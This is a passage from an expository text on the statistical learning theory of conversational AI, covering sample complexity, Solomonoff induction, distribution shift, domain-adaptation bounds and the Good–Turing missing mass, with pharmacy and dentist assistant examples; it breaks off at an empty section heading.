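The learner again needs 69,775 examples to reach 1 percent error with a rule of 1,000 bits, even though it can now choose from infinitely many rules. One of these is a memorised list of spam, but its description gets longer with every email on it, so the learner will choose a shorter rule if one fits equally well.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a preference of this kind a soft inductive bias. His running example is a curve with many adjustable terms, fitted with a heavier penalty on the higher-order terms. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is straight, and if they don't, it can still bend. He argues that large neural networks generalise for the same reason, despite having enough parameters to fit pure noise.

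So the amount of data a learner needs depends on how complex the right rule is relative to that learner's bias. A rule that is short in one description language may be very long in another, and a learner with the wrong bias needs more examples for the same task. Using a broad set of rules adds few examples by comparison. Yang and colleagues note that a general-purpose set a million times larger than a specialist's adds only about 20 bits, which in the case above means about 1,400 more examples.

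The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. This dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number lies between *a* and *b*" have a VC dimension of 2, although there are infinitely many of them. If the dimension is infinite, as it can be when behaviour has no limit to its complexity, no single number of examples is enough for every rule in the set. With a preference for short rules, each rule needs only a finite number of examples, but that number may grow without limit as the rules get longer. The number needed for conversation therefore depends on the length of the shortest adequate description of a good conversationalist, which nobody knows.

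Existing language models give some idea of the scale. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives guarantees for models of up to 70 billion parameters, with each parameter compressed to between two and four bits. At two bits per parameter, the largest model is 140 billion bits, while the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens. Successive tokens are not independent, so the paper compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text, which does not require independence.

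The guarantees are weak, though. They are "non-vacuous", which means only that they beat guessing every token uniformly at random. They cover new continuations of contexts from the training data but not new contexts, which a conversation soon produces. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) adds that such bounds apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original. Lotfi and colleagues also found that as they compressed models further, the models lost memorised facts faster than the ability to recognise structured patterns, as one would expect if facts must be stored one by one, like directory entries, while patterns follow from a general rule, like the rule for adding.

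Counting parameters also overstates how complex a model is. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by recording how to retrain it. A student model generates candidate training texts, a stronger teacher picks which one the student will learn from, and the record contains only the teacher's choices. These choices take few bits to record when the two models nearly agree. Compute-optimal language models, whose size and training data are balanced to get the best performance from a given amount of computation, took about one bit per parameter to describe. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions. The resulting generalization guarantees get tighter as compute-optimal models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) had found the same trend by another method.

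Enough data doesn't help a learner that can't find the rule. Suppose each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules scrambles its input with a different 1,000-bit secret key. Any key that fits 70,000 random examples will almost certainly predict at least 99 percent of new cases, but if the cipher is well designed, no known method finds such a key in a reasonable time. Aaronson notes the same obstacle in grammar, where an efficient general method for inferring even simple kinds of formal grammar from random examples would also break cryptosystems such as RSA. These are worst-case results, however, and children evidently do learn the grammars they encounter.

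### Predicting any computable source

The bounds so far have relied on independent examples or on contexts from the training data. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of description length, devised a predictor in the 1960s that needs neither. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and feed it a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs are likelier than long ones. The probability that the output begins with a text *x* is

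$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. To predict the next symbol *a*, divide *M*(*xa*) by *M*(*x*). This amounts to starting with every possible program, discarding those that contradict the text so far, and letting the rest vote with weights that favour the short ones.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, set out the guarantee. Suppose the text comes from a source with probabilities μ that some program can compute, and let *K*(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Then

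$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

where *x*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before step *t*. The left-hand side adds up the expected squared gap between the predicted and the true probabilities over an endless text, and the total is finite. *O*(1) is a constant that depends on the choice of computer. If the source's program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693 plus that constant. Leaving the constant aside, the gap exceeds 0.1 at no more than about 69,000 steps on average, however long the text goes on. The original result was for binary sequences, and Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, extended it to any finite alphabet, which would include a vocabulary of tokens.

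This holds because the source's own program contributes to the mixture, so *M* gives every text, up to a constant factor, at least 2^(−*K*) times the probability that the source gives it. Taking logarithms shows that, apart from the constant, the predictor's total cross-entropy loss can exceed the source's by at most *K* ln 2, which also limits the squared gaps. The finite total covers only this excess, not the loss due to uncertainty in the source itself.

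The source need not be stationary or have a short memory. It can refer back to round 3 in round 7, change the subject or drift over decades, as long as a program could compute its probabilities. This refutes, in principle, the claim that endlessly varied behaviour of this kind cannot be learned from finite data.

The inequality between *M* and the source also holds, on any text, when any computable predictor replaces the source. The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is therefore at most about *K* ln 2 above that of any program of *K* bits, even if, as Landgrebe and Smith would object, no program can compute the probabilities of human conversation. If some program could predict conversation well, so could this predictor, after a finite amount of text. The theorem does not establish that such a program exists, but the endless variety of conversation is no reason to think that it doesn't.

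None of this provides a usable algorithm, because no program can compute *M*. That would require knowing, for every possible program, whether it will eventually print the text so far, and a program that has run for a year without finishing might print the next word tomorrow. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations from below, but there is no way to tell how close they are. The program length for conversation is also unknown and could be enormous, since the program might have to include much of human culture.

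The guarantee has two further limits, even in theory. It bounds the total number of errors but not their timing, so a source that has been simple for years can still change and cause a burst of them. And, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, the predictor sees the right answer after every guess, while an ordinary supervised learner gets no more answers once training ends.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) proposes that language models come close to Solomonoff induction in practice. There is some evidence that they also favour simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and found that the probability GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula became more complex. Even untrained networks with random parameters favoured simple,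 repetitive sequences. However, favouring simplicity does not give a language model Solomonoff's guarantee, because training searches only a tiny part of the space of programs.

### Averages with heavy tails

Infinite statistical variance is a separate and smaller problem. It affects averages of quantities that are occasionally enormous, such as the compensation a company pays when its chatbot gives bad advice. The usual estimate, the sample mean, is unreliable for these quantities because one huge payment can dominate it.

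The sample mean can be a poor choice even when the variance is finite. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, compare it with an alternative called median-of-means. Let σ² be the variance and *n* the number of observations. If finite variance is the only assumption, the best general guarantee for the sample mean is an error of at most about

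$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\delta}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Median-of-means splits the observations into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. One huge payment then spoils only one group, and the result is far off only if at least half the groups are. Its error is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For a one-in-a-million risk of a larger error, 1/δ is a million but 32 ln(1/δ) is only about 442. The sample mean therefore needs about 2,300 times as many observations for the same guarantee as the alternative, which uses 111 groups here.

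Median-of-means still works when the variance is infinite, as long as the average of |*X* − mean|^(1+α) is finite for some α between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−α/(1+α)), and no method can do better in general, apart from constant factors. In the earlier example of pauses, where the chance of a pause longer than *t* seconds was *t*⁻¹·⁵, α can be anything below 0.5, so halving the error takes roughly eight times as many pauses, compared with four times when the variance is finite. The method can't be used if the mean is infinite, because there is then no finite average to estimate.

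The same idea works for fitting models. *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013) combines separate estimates from random subsets of the data, and for linear regression this comes close to the best possible rate. There is a simpler remedy for the heavy-tailed cross-entropy loss of language models. This loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual next token approaches zero, so Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's prediction with a small share of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a share of 1 percent, every token has a probability of at least one in a million, so the loss on any token is at most 13.8.

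## How closely deployment must resemble the training data

The sample sizes above hold only if deployment cases come from the training distribution. When they don't, Landgrebe and Smith's other condition applies, that new inputs be "sufficiently similar" to the training set. No single number can measure this similarity, because the kind of change matters as well as its size. A spam filter may handle a large amount of unfamiliar mail and then fail because a word it relies on has changed meaning.

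### Three kinds of distribution shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right output for each input stays the same. If a pharmacy trains an assistant on daytime calls and then uses it at night, more of the callers will have a feverish child, but the right advice about a feverish child is the same at any hour.

Under label shift, the mix of outputs changes but each output goes with the same kinds of input as before. Suppose a dentist's assistant has to pick out cancellations, and 20 percent of people who are cancelling write only "It's about tomorrow", as do 10 percent of everyone else. If 5 percent of all messages are cancellations, a message with this wording has about a 10 percent chance of being one. On a snowy day, when 60 percent are cancellations, the chance is 75 percent, so the best guess changes even though each group words its messages as before.

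Under concept shift, the right output for the same input changes. For example, if a dentist changes her closing time, every old answer to "When do you close?" becomes wrong.

Whether a change is concept shift or covariate shift depends on what the input includes. If the dentist puts her current hours in the prompt, a question with the new hours is a new input. This turns concept shift into covariate shift, and the old examples at least remain correct for the old hours.

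### Weighting examples by the density ratio

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an input in training and *q*(*x*) its probability in deployment. The density ratio is how many times likelier the input is in deployment:

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

If there is only covariate shift and the ratio never exceeds 10, a rule that is wrong on 1 percent of deployment inputs must be wrong on at least 0.1 percent of training inputs. In the earlier example with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules, about 700,000 examples therefore suffice, compared with 70,000 without shift. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. It allows some inputs to have enormous ratios, as long as no set of inputs whose share of deployment is at least the tolerated error is extremely rare in training.

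That argument assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. If none is, the learner has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, and it should make that trade for the deployment mix. The density ratio makes this possible, because the average loss ℓ in deployment equals a weighted average in training:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(h,x) = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(h,x)$$

In this method, called importance weighting, the engineer first estimates the weight *w* for each training input, usually by comparing the training inputs with a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. She then multiplies the loss on each training example by its weight and picks the model with the lowest weighted average loss.

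Suppose calls about feverish children make up 5 percent of the pharmacy's daytime calls and 30 percent of its night calls. Each fever call then gets a weight of 6, and every other call about 0.74. An assistant that is wrong on 20 percent of fever calls and 2 percent of the rest has a daytime error rate of 2.9 percent. Weighting the same daytime calls gives 7.4 percent, its error rate at night, without the pharmacy having to label any night calls.

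Weighting does not always improve the model. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this in 2000, and Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. For every input, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. If one setting of the model's parameters does that for all inputs, it is best for any mix of inputs, and training without weights will find it given enough data. Weights matter when the model is too simple for this. An engineer fitting a straight line to a curve, for example, has to choose which stretch of the curve to fit well. Large language models are very flexible, so the scarcity of relevant examples is probably a bigger problem for them than the lack of weights.

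### What shifted examples are worth

Uneven weights waste data, because a few examples end up deciding the result. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}$$

The effective sample size equals *n* if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single example has all the weight. The pharmacy's 10,000 daytime calls are worth about 4,300 night calls.

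The effective number of examples can fall much further. Suppose each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 in training and μ in deployment. The density ratio is then exp(μ*x* − μ²/2), the average of its square over the training distribution is exp(μ²), and *n* training examples are worth about *n* exp(−μ²) examples from deployment.

| Deployment mean μ | What 10,000 training examples are worth | How many of them lie above μ |
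| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,700 | 1,590 |
| 2 | 180 | 230 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 |

Half of all deployment inputs lie above μ. At μ = 3, only about 13 training examples cover that half, while thousands of examples near 0 have weights of about 0.01. Every deployment input is still inside the support of the training distribution, because a bell curve gives some probability to every interval. Deployment inputs can therefore be inside the support without resembling the training data in any useful sense.

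The last row of the table is too pessimistic, however. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment cases:

$$D = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" proves that estimating a deployment average by reweighting training examples takes roughly *e*ᴰ of them, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution. A much larger sample is enough, and a much smaller one can give a badly wrong estimate. The threshold is sharp only if the logarithm of the ratio of deployment probability to training probability stays close to its deployment average. If the two distributions are bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart,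 *D* is μ²/2, so at μ = 3 the threshold is about 90 examples, give or take a factor of 20. The effective sample size in this example implies that about 8,100 training examples are worth only one deployment example.

The two figures differ because squaring the weights greatly increases the influence of the largest ones. At μ = 3, the average squared weight comes mostly from inputs near 6, but only about one training input in a billion is above 6, so a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none that large. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that *e*ᴰ never exceeds the average squared weight, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

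Even the KL measure requires impractically many training conversations when conversations are long. Chatterjee and Diaconis use an example of coin tosses, which can represent a conversation made up of 1,000 yes-or-no choices. If people say yes half the time in training and 60 percent of the time in deployment, each choice adds only 0.02 to *D*, but the total is 20, so the learner needs about *e*²⁰, or 500 million, conversations. The number is this large because this calculation treats each conversation as an indivisible case. If the right response to each choice doesn't depend on the others, a learner can treat the choices separately, and the density ratio for a single choice is at most 1.2.

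### What unlabelled deployment data can show

Density ratios are hard to estimate when inputs almost never recur, and they count every difference between training and deployment, however irrelevant. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, count only the differences that could affect the learner's rules. For every rule *h* in the learner's set *H*,

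$$L_{\text{dep}}(h) \leq L_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the error rate in deployment, and *L*_train(*h*) is the error rate on new cases from the training distribution. The next term measures how far the two distributions diverge. Any two rules in *H* disagree at some rate in training and at some rate in deployment, and half of *d* is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. An engineer can estimate *d* from unlabelled samples, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the training and deployment error rates that any single rule in *H* achieves.

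The bound follows from comparing *h* with that best joint rule, *h*\*. When *h* is wrong in deployment, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment exceeds their rate in training by at most *d*/2, and whenever they disagree in training, one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. With a training error of 2 percent, a divergence term (*d*/2) of 5 percent and a λ of 3 percent, the deployment error is at most 10 percent.

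Measuring λ requires labels from deployment, because λ includes an error rate there. Suppose callers to the pharmacy ask "Can I collect it now?", and the answer is yes by day and no at night. If the input doesn't include the time, no rule can answer correctly in both periods, and λ goes up. Recordings of the night callers' questions would not reveal this, because night callers ask exactly what daytime callers ask. If the pharmacy had enough labels to measure λ, it could measure the assistant's deployment error directly. A few labels are still useful, and Ben-David and colleagues show how to train on a mixture of many old examples and a few new ones, where the best mixture depends on the divergence.

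Reducing one term can also increase another. A larger set of rules is more likely to include one that does well in both settings, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of rules that could disagree in deployment, which raises *d*. If *H* contains everything a large neural network can compute, the divergence term may be close to 1, which would make the bound useless. Aaronson and colleagues say that the required closeness almost never holds in cases of practical interest. For a network that tells cats from dogs, the divergence can be as large as possible just because the top-left pixel was red in every training photo and is yellow in every new one.

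### Why plausible assumptions are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift cannot replace the assumption of a small λ, though it is easier to accept. However many labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs the learner gets, covariate shift plus a small divergence does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift plus a small λ. By the earlier bound, a small divergence and a small λ are enough together, without covariate shift.

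The counterexample for a small divergence uses points on a line. Training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny distance, all labelled 0, and deployment inputs are the even multiples. The learner's rules are thresholds, which label everything below some point 1 and everything above it 0. Because the two sets of points are interleaved, any threshold has nearly the same fraction of each set below it, so the divergence is tiny. But the even points might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and either is consistent with covariate shift because no input occurs in both training and deployment. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100 percent, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

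This is close to the situation in dialogue, where long messages almost never recur. The same paper points out that when the number of possible inputs far exceeds the size of the samples, nearly any behaviour of the labels is compatible with covariate shift. The assumption that the same message deserves the same reply is therefore weak when messages rarely repeat.

Weighting isn't always reliable either. In another pair of examples, the learner has exactly the same data and only the deployment labels differ. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best unweighted threshold is 0.7, which labels every deployment input 0, while weighting moves the threshold to 1 and labels them all 1. Weighting therefore cuts the error from 100 percent to zero if the deployment labels are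 1, as in training, but raises it from zero to 100 percent if concept shift has changed them to 0.

When deployment differs from the training data, the amount of data needed can also depend on the number of possible inputs, which played no part in the bounds without shift. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of these settings, most of the data can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are much easier to collect, and the number of labelled examples needed again depends only on the VC dimension.

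### Cases outside the support

If a deployment input had no chance of appearing in training, its density ratio is infinite and there is no training example to weight. For example, a pharmacy assistant trained only on questions about people may get a call about a parrot. Two deployment problems can share all the training data and still require opposite answers about the parrot, so no learner using only that data can guarantee a low error on both, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

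*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when there are infinitely many inputs, a training set of any given size can fail to show which rule is right, even with only three candidate yes-or-no rules. At least two of the three rules must give the same answer on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs, and a training set drawn from those inputs can't separate that pair. A guarantee therefore has to specify which inputs the training set covers as well as which rules are possible.

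Some guarantees cover strings longer than any in training. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 result about finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states that read a string one symbol at a time. Correct labels for all strings of up to 2*q* − 2 symbols determine the behaviour of any automaton with at most *q* states on strings of every length. For 50 states, this requires labels for all strings of up to 98 symbols. Even with a two-letter alphabet, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ such strings, so the guarantee is far from practical. For linear context-free grammars, which can express somewhat more than finite automata, no computable formula based on the grammar's size gives a sufficient maximum length for the training strings.

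A more practical kind of guarantee holds even when deployment differs from training in ways that don't matter. Aaronson and colleagues consider rules that use at most *k* of the available features. A learned rule that fits enough training examples will also do well in deployment if the features used by either it or the true rule have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change completely. Not knowing which features matter requires few extra examples. There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five of the spam filter's 57 features, but this adds only about 1,500 examples at 1 percent error.

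The features the learned rule uses have to match between training and deployment because the rule may have picked up something irrelevant. If every training email contained "george", an otherwise correct filter that reverses its verdict whenever "george" is missing would fit the training data perfectly but be wrong about every email the dentist gets without that word. A preference for rules with few features makes such a filter less likely. In conversation, it is hard to say what the features are. Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to rules that depend on a few combinations of features, but it is unclear whether good conversation depends on only a few features or combinations of them.

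### Extrapolating from smooth behaviour

Stronger assumptions about the rule allow prediction well beyond the training inputs. A polynomial of low degree that stays close to zero over an interval can't become large just outside it. For example, if the error of a fitted model is a cubic polynomial that stays within 0.01 of zero between −1 and 1, it must be within 0.26 of zero at 2.

Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, turn this into a general inequality. If the fitted function *f* and the true one *f*\* are polynomials of degree at most *d*, then

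$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(f-f^*)^2\big] \leq C_d\,\left(\max_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{2d}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(f-f^*)^2\big]$$

where *C*_d depends only on the degree. The deployment distribution must be log-concave, a class that includes bell curves and even spreads over an interval. The density ratio appears upside down here, so it can be finite when the usual one is infinite. If training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs between 0 and 2, the inverted ratio is at most 2. The squared error then grows by a factor of at most 4*C*₁ for straight lines, but about a million times *C*₁₀ for polynomials of degree 10. By bringing in a third distribution that covers both ranges, Kalavasis and colleagues also get a guarantee when training and deployment have no inputs in common.

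The paper illustrates the result with a wavy surface, sin(2π*x*) sin(2π*y*), and training inputs from a small rectangle. A polynomial of degree 20 continued the pattern over much of the surrounding area, but a standard six-layer piecewise-linear neural network failed completely outside the rectangle. The surface is not a low-degree polynomial, so the example illustrates the theorem but does not test it.

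Neural networks need not fail in this way. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their behaviour in a small region determines them everywhere they extend. With suitable polynomials or specially constructed networks, the error outside the training region keeps shrinking as the number of examples grows, apart from the part caused by label noise. This holds for any deployment distribution within a larger region, whose size depends on how smooth the function is. By contrast, a bound that adds a fixed penalty for the distance between the training and deployment distributions can't fall below that penalty, however much data there is.

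Conversation lacks this kind of smoothness. "Take it with alcohol" and "Don't take it with alcohol" differ by one word and have opposite meanings. Kalavasis and colleagues give a counterexample for yes-or-no features that applies directly. Even a polynomial of degree 1 that is zero whenever the first feature is "no" can take any value when that feature is "yes". If no caller in training was pregnant, an assistant can be right about every caller in training and wrong about every pregnant caller. Their guarantee holds again if no single feature has much influence on the model's error, but in medical advice a single feature often does.

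### Predicting past a tipping point

Some learned models can predict the onset of chaos, which Landgrebe and Smith regard as a barrier to modelling. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on families of systems that differ in one control parameter, such as the strength of heating in a simplified model of atmospheric convection. The training data covered only settings in which the convection model settles into a steady state. Standard networks failed at the transition to chaos, but networks in which the control parameter could affect only a few connections reproduced the chaotic behaviour far beyond the training range.

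Trede and colleagues also derive a limit on how far such predictions can be reliable. It applies to models that advance in discrete time steps and whose parameters change in a straight line with a learned feature *l*, which tracks the control parameter. Near any given state, the matrix *J*₀ + *lJ*₁ describes how the model carries a small disturbance forward by one step. In the real system this matrix follows a curve as the control parameter changes, and the leading part of the mismatch is

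$$R(l) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J_0 - I + l J_1)^2$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The reliable range is the set of values of *l* for which the size of *R*(*l*) stays below a chosen tolerance.

For example, suppose the difference between a cup of tea's temperature and the room's decays at rate *l*, and the model takes steps of 0.1 minutes. Each step actually multiplies the difference by exp(−0.1*l*), but a straight-line model multiplies it by 1 − 0.1*l*. Here *J*₀ is 1 and *J*₁ is −0.1, so *R* is (0.1*l*)²/2. With a tolerance of 0.02, the range ends at *l* = 2, where the true factor is 0.819 and the model's is 0.8. At *l* = 10 the true factor is 0.37 and the model's is 0, so the model predicts that the tea cools to room temperature in a single step.

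The formula shows where to stop trusting the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is right everywhere before that point. It assumes that the model has already learned the straight-line part correctly and that the control parameter enters the real equations in a simple way. These systems also have only a few variables, so success with them is little evidence that the method would work for a brain. *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026), which gives error bounds for a related method, points out that any predicted path of a chaotic system will eventually diverge from the real one, even if the model has the long-run statistics right. As with the realistic storms, a conversational system may only need to get those statistics right.

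### Declining to answer

A system that may decline to answer needs weaker assumptions. In PQ learning, as *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) defines it, the learner produces a classifier and a selector that decides which inputs the classifier should handle. The goal is to make few errors on the deployment inputs that the selector accepts, while rejecting few inputs from the training distribution. The guarantee for accepted inputs still depends on some rule doing well in both training and deployment, so the problem of λ remains, but the system no longer has to classify inputs unlike anything in training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of actions, which a system can stop partway through.

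In dialogue, rejecting an input would mean saying "I don't know" or handing the caller to a pharmacist. But the guarantee does not limit how many deployment inputs the system rejects. An assistant trained on English calls could satisfy it by turning away every caller who speaks Icelandic.

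## Rare cases and the share of behaviour never seen in training

An assistant that turns away every unfamiliar call is useful only if such calls are uncommon. How common they are depends on what counts as familiar. If a conversation is familiar only when the training data contain it word for word, almost no conversation of significant length is familiar, however much data is stored.

### A machine that looks up every conversation

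In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that converses by looking up stored conversations. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each later remark, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typing to both.

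Block wanted to show that sensible replies do not prove intelligence, so his machine only had to be logically possible. He considers the objection that it would be too big. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences (a figure he admits is arbitrary) and an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He says that tricks for saving memory would only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

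Shieber (2007), in *The Turing test as interactive proof*, calculated how soon such a machine would fail if it had to fit inside the universe. He put the universe's storage capacity at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, or roughly 2⁶⁷⁰. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the machine would run out of storage after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even a capacity of 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would extend the limit only to about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, shortens the original estimate by allowing for communication time.

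The same method gives the number of conversations of any length. A conversation of 500 words has about 2,850 characters, counting spaces, and therefore carries about 2,850 bits. Nearly all the probability then falls on about

$$2^{2850} \approx 10^{858}$$

typical conversations. This count already leaves out gibberish.

For comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 8B language model, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). At about 4.7 characters per token, that is as much text as 60 billion (6 × 10¹⁰) conversations of 500 words.

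The figure of one bit per character comes from Claude Shannon, who in 1951 asked people to guess the next letter of a text. Language models give similar results. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token, which is roughly one bit per character if a token is three or four characters long. The true rate may be lower, because Scheibner and colleagues found that web text becomes slightly more predictable as a model is given more of it, up to at least 10,000 characters. But there would still be about 10⁴²⁹ conversations at half a bit per character, and about 10⁸⁶ at a tenth of a bit.

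No dataset can hold more than a negligible share of these conversations, so a machine that converses well on topics the judge chooses cannot be looking up its replies. Shieber adds that if a machine could handle fewer than half of all conversations, its chance of replying sensibly in more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones would be below about 1 in 500.

### Estimating the missing mass

For shorter utterances, which do recur, it makes sense to ask how much a dataset leaves out. The missing mass is the total probability of all cases that have not yet appeared in a sample. Nobody can add up those probabilities directly, since the cases are unknown, but Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate the total, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If *N*₁ is the number of cases that occur exactly once in a sample of size *n*, the Good–Turing estimate is

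$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If a company records 1,000,000 utterances from callers and 400,000 of them occur only once, the next utterance has about a 40 percent chance of being new.

The reason is that an utterance picked at random from the sample is missing from the other 999,999 only if it occurred once in the full sample, which has a probability of 400,000 in 1,000,000. The next caller's utterance has nearly the same probability of being missing from the sample, provided that it comes from the same distribution. For a random sample of this size, the estimate is normally accurate to within a percentage point.

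The missing mass depends on what counts as the same case. For example, "When do you close?" and "What time do you shut?" are different wordings of the same question. The missing mass is close to 100 percent for messages of several paragraphs, much lower for questions grouped by meaning, and lower still for single words.

A large missing mass also does not have to mean a high error rate. If *M* is the missing mass, the overall error rate is

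$$(1 - M) \times \text{error rate on seen cases} + M \times \text{error rate on new cases}$$

The missing mass *M* determines the error rate only for a learner that cannot generalise. If *M* is 40 percent, a lookup machine that is right on all seen cases and wrong on all new ones has an error rate of 40 percent. With the same *M*, a learner that is wrong on 1 percent of seen cases and 3 percent of new ones has an error rate of 1.8 percent.

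### How slowly new cases run out

Collecting more data reduces the missing mass, but often very slowly. In many kinds of data, an item's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. For example, the most common word in an English text occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out what this means for a learner that only memorises. The learner stores every item it sees with its label, and makes an error whenever a new item turns up. If item *i* has probability θᵢ, the expected error after *n* examples is

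$$E_n = \sum_i \theta_i (1 - \theta_i)^n$$

because item *i* causes an error only if it is absent from all *n* examples and then appears. This is also the expected missing mass.

If there are *m* equally common items, the error is about *e*^(−*n*/*m*), which soon becomes tiny. With 100,000 items and a million examples, it is below 0.005 percent. Under Zipf's law, with θᵢ proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)) and no end to the list of items, the error instead falls in proportion to

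$$n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

For α = 1, halving the error takes four times as much data. For α = 0.1, a much heavier tail, it takes about 2,000 times as much. The error is then about a third after a million examples and still over 9 percent after a trillion. It never reaches zero, because every sample, however large, misses some rare items.

Word frequencies have an even heavier tail. In a text of 20,469 words that Hutter analysed, more than half of the different words occur only once. To estimate the chance that the next word will be new, the Good–Turing method divides the number of words that occur once by all 20,469, not by the number of different words. If the text had 4,000 different words and 2,200 of them occurred once, the chance would be about 11 percent.

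Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning because it cannot generalise, and he does not know whether his formula for the exponent holds more widely. But according to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the same mathematics appears in a theory of neural networks in which the items are discrete skills rather than words or sentences, and a network masters the most frequently needed skills first. If that theory is right, a language model could handle new sentences easily and still be slow to learn skills that its training text rarely requires.

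Slow progress on rare cases does the most harm when those cases are dangerous. Suppose one call in 10,000 to a pharmacy chain involves a lethal combination of medicines. If an assistant gets all of these calls wrong, its average error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but with a million calls a year it gives about 100 people lethal advice. A random test of 1,000 calls has a 90 percent chance of including no such call. The pharmacy would have to seek out examples, which it can do only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

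### Why accurate models memorise

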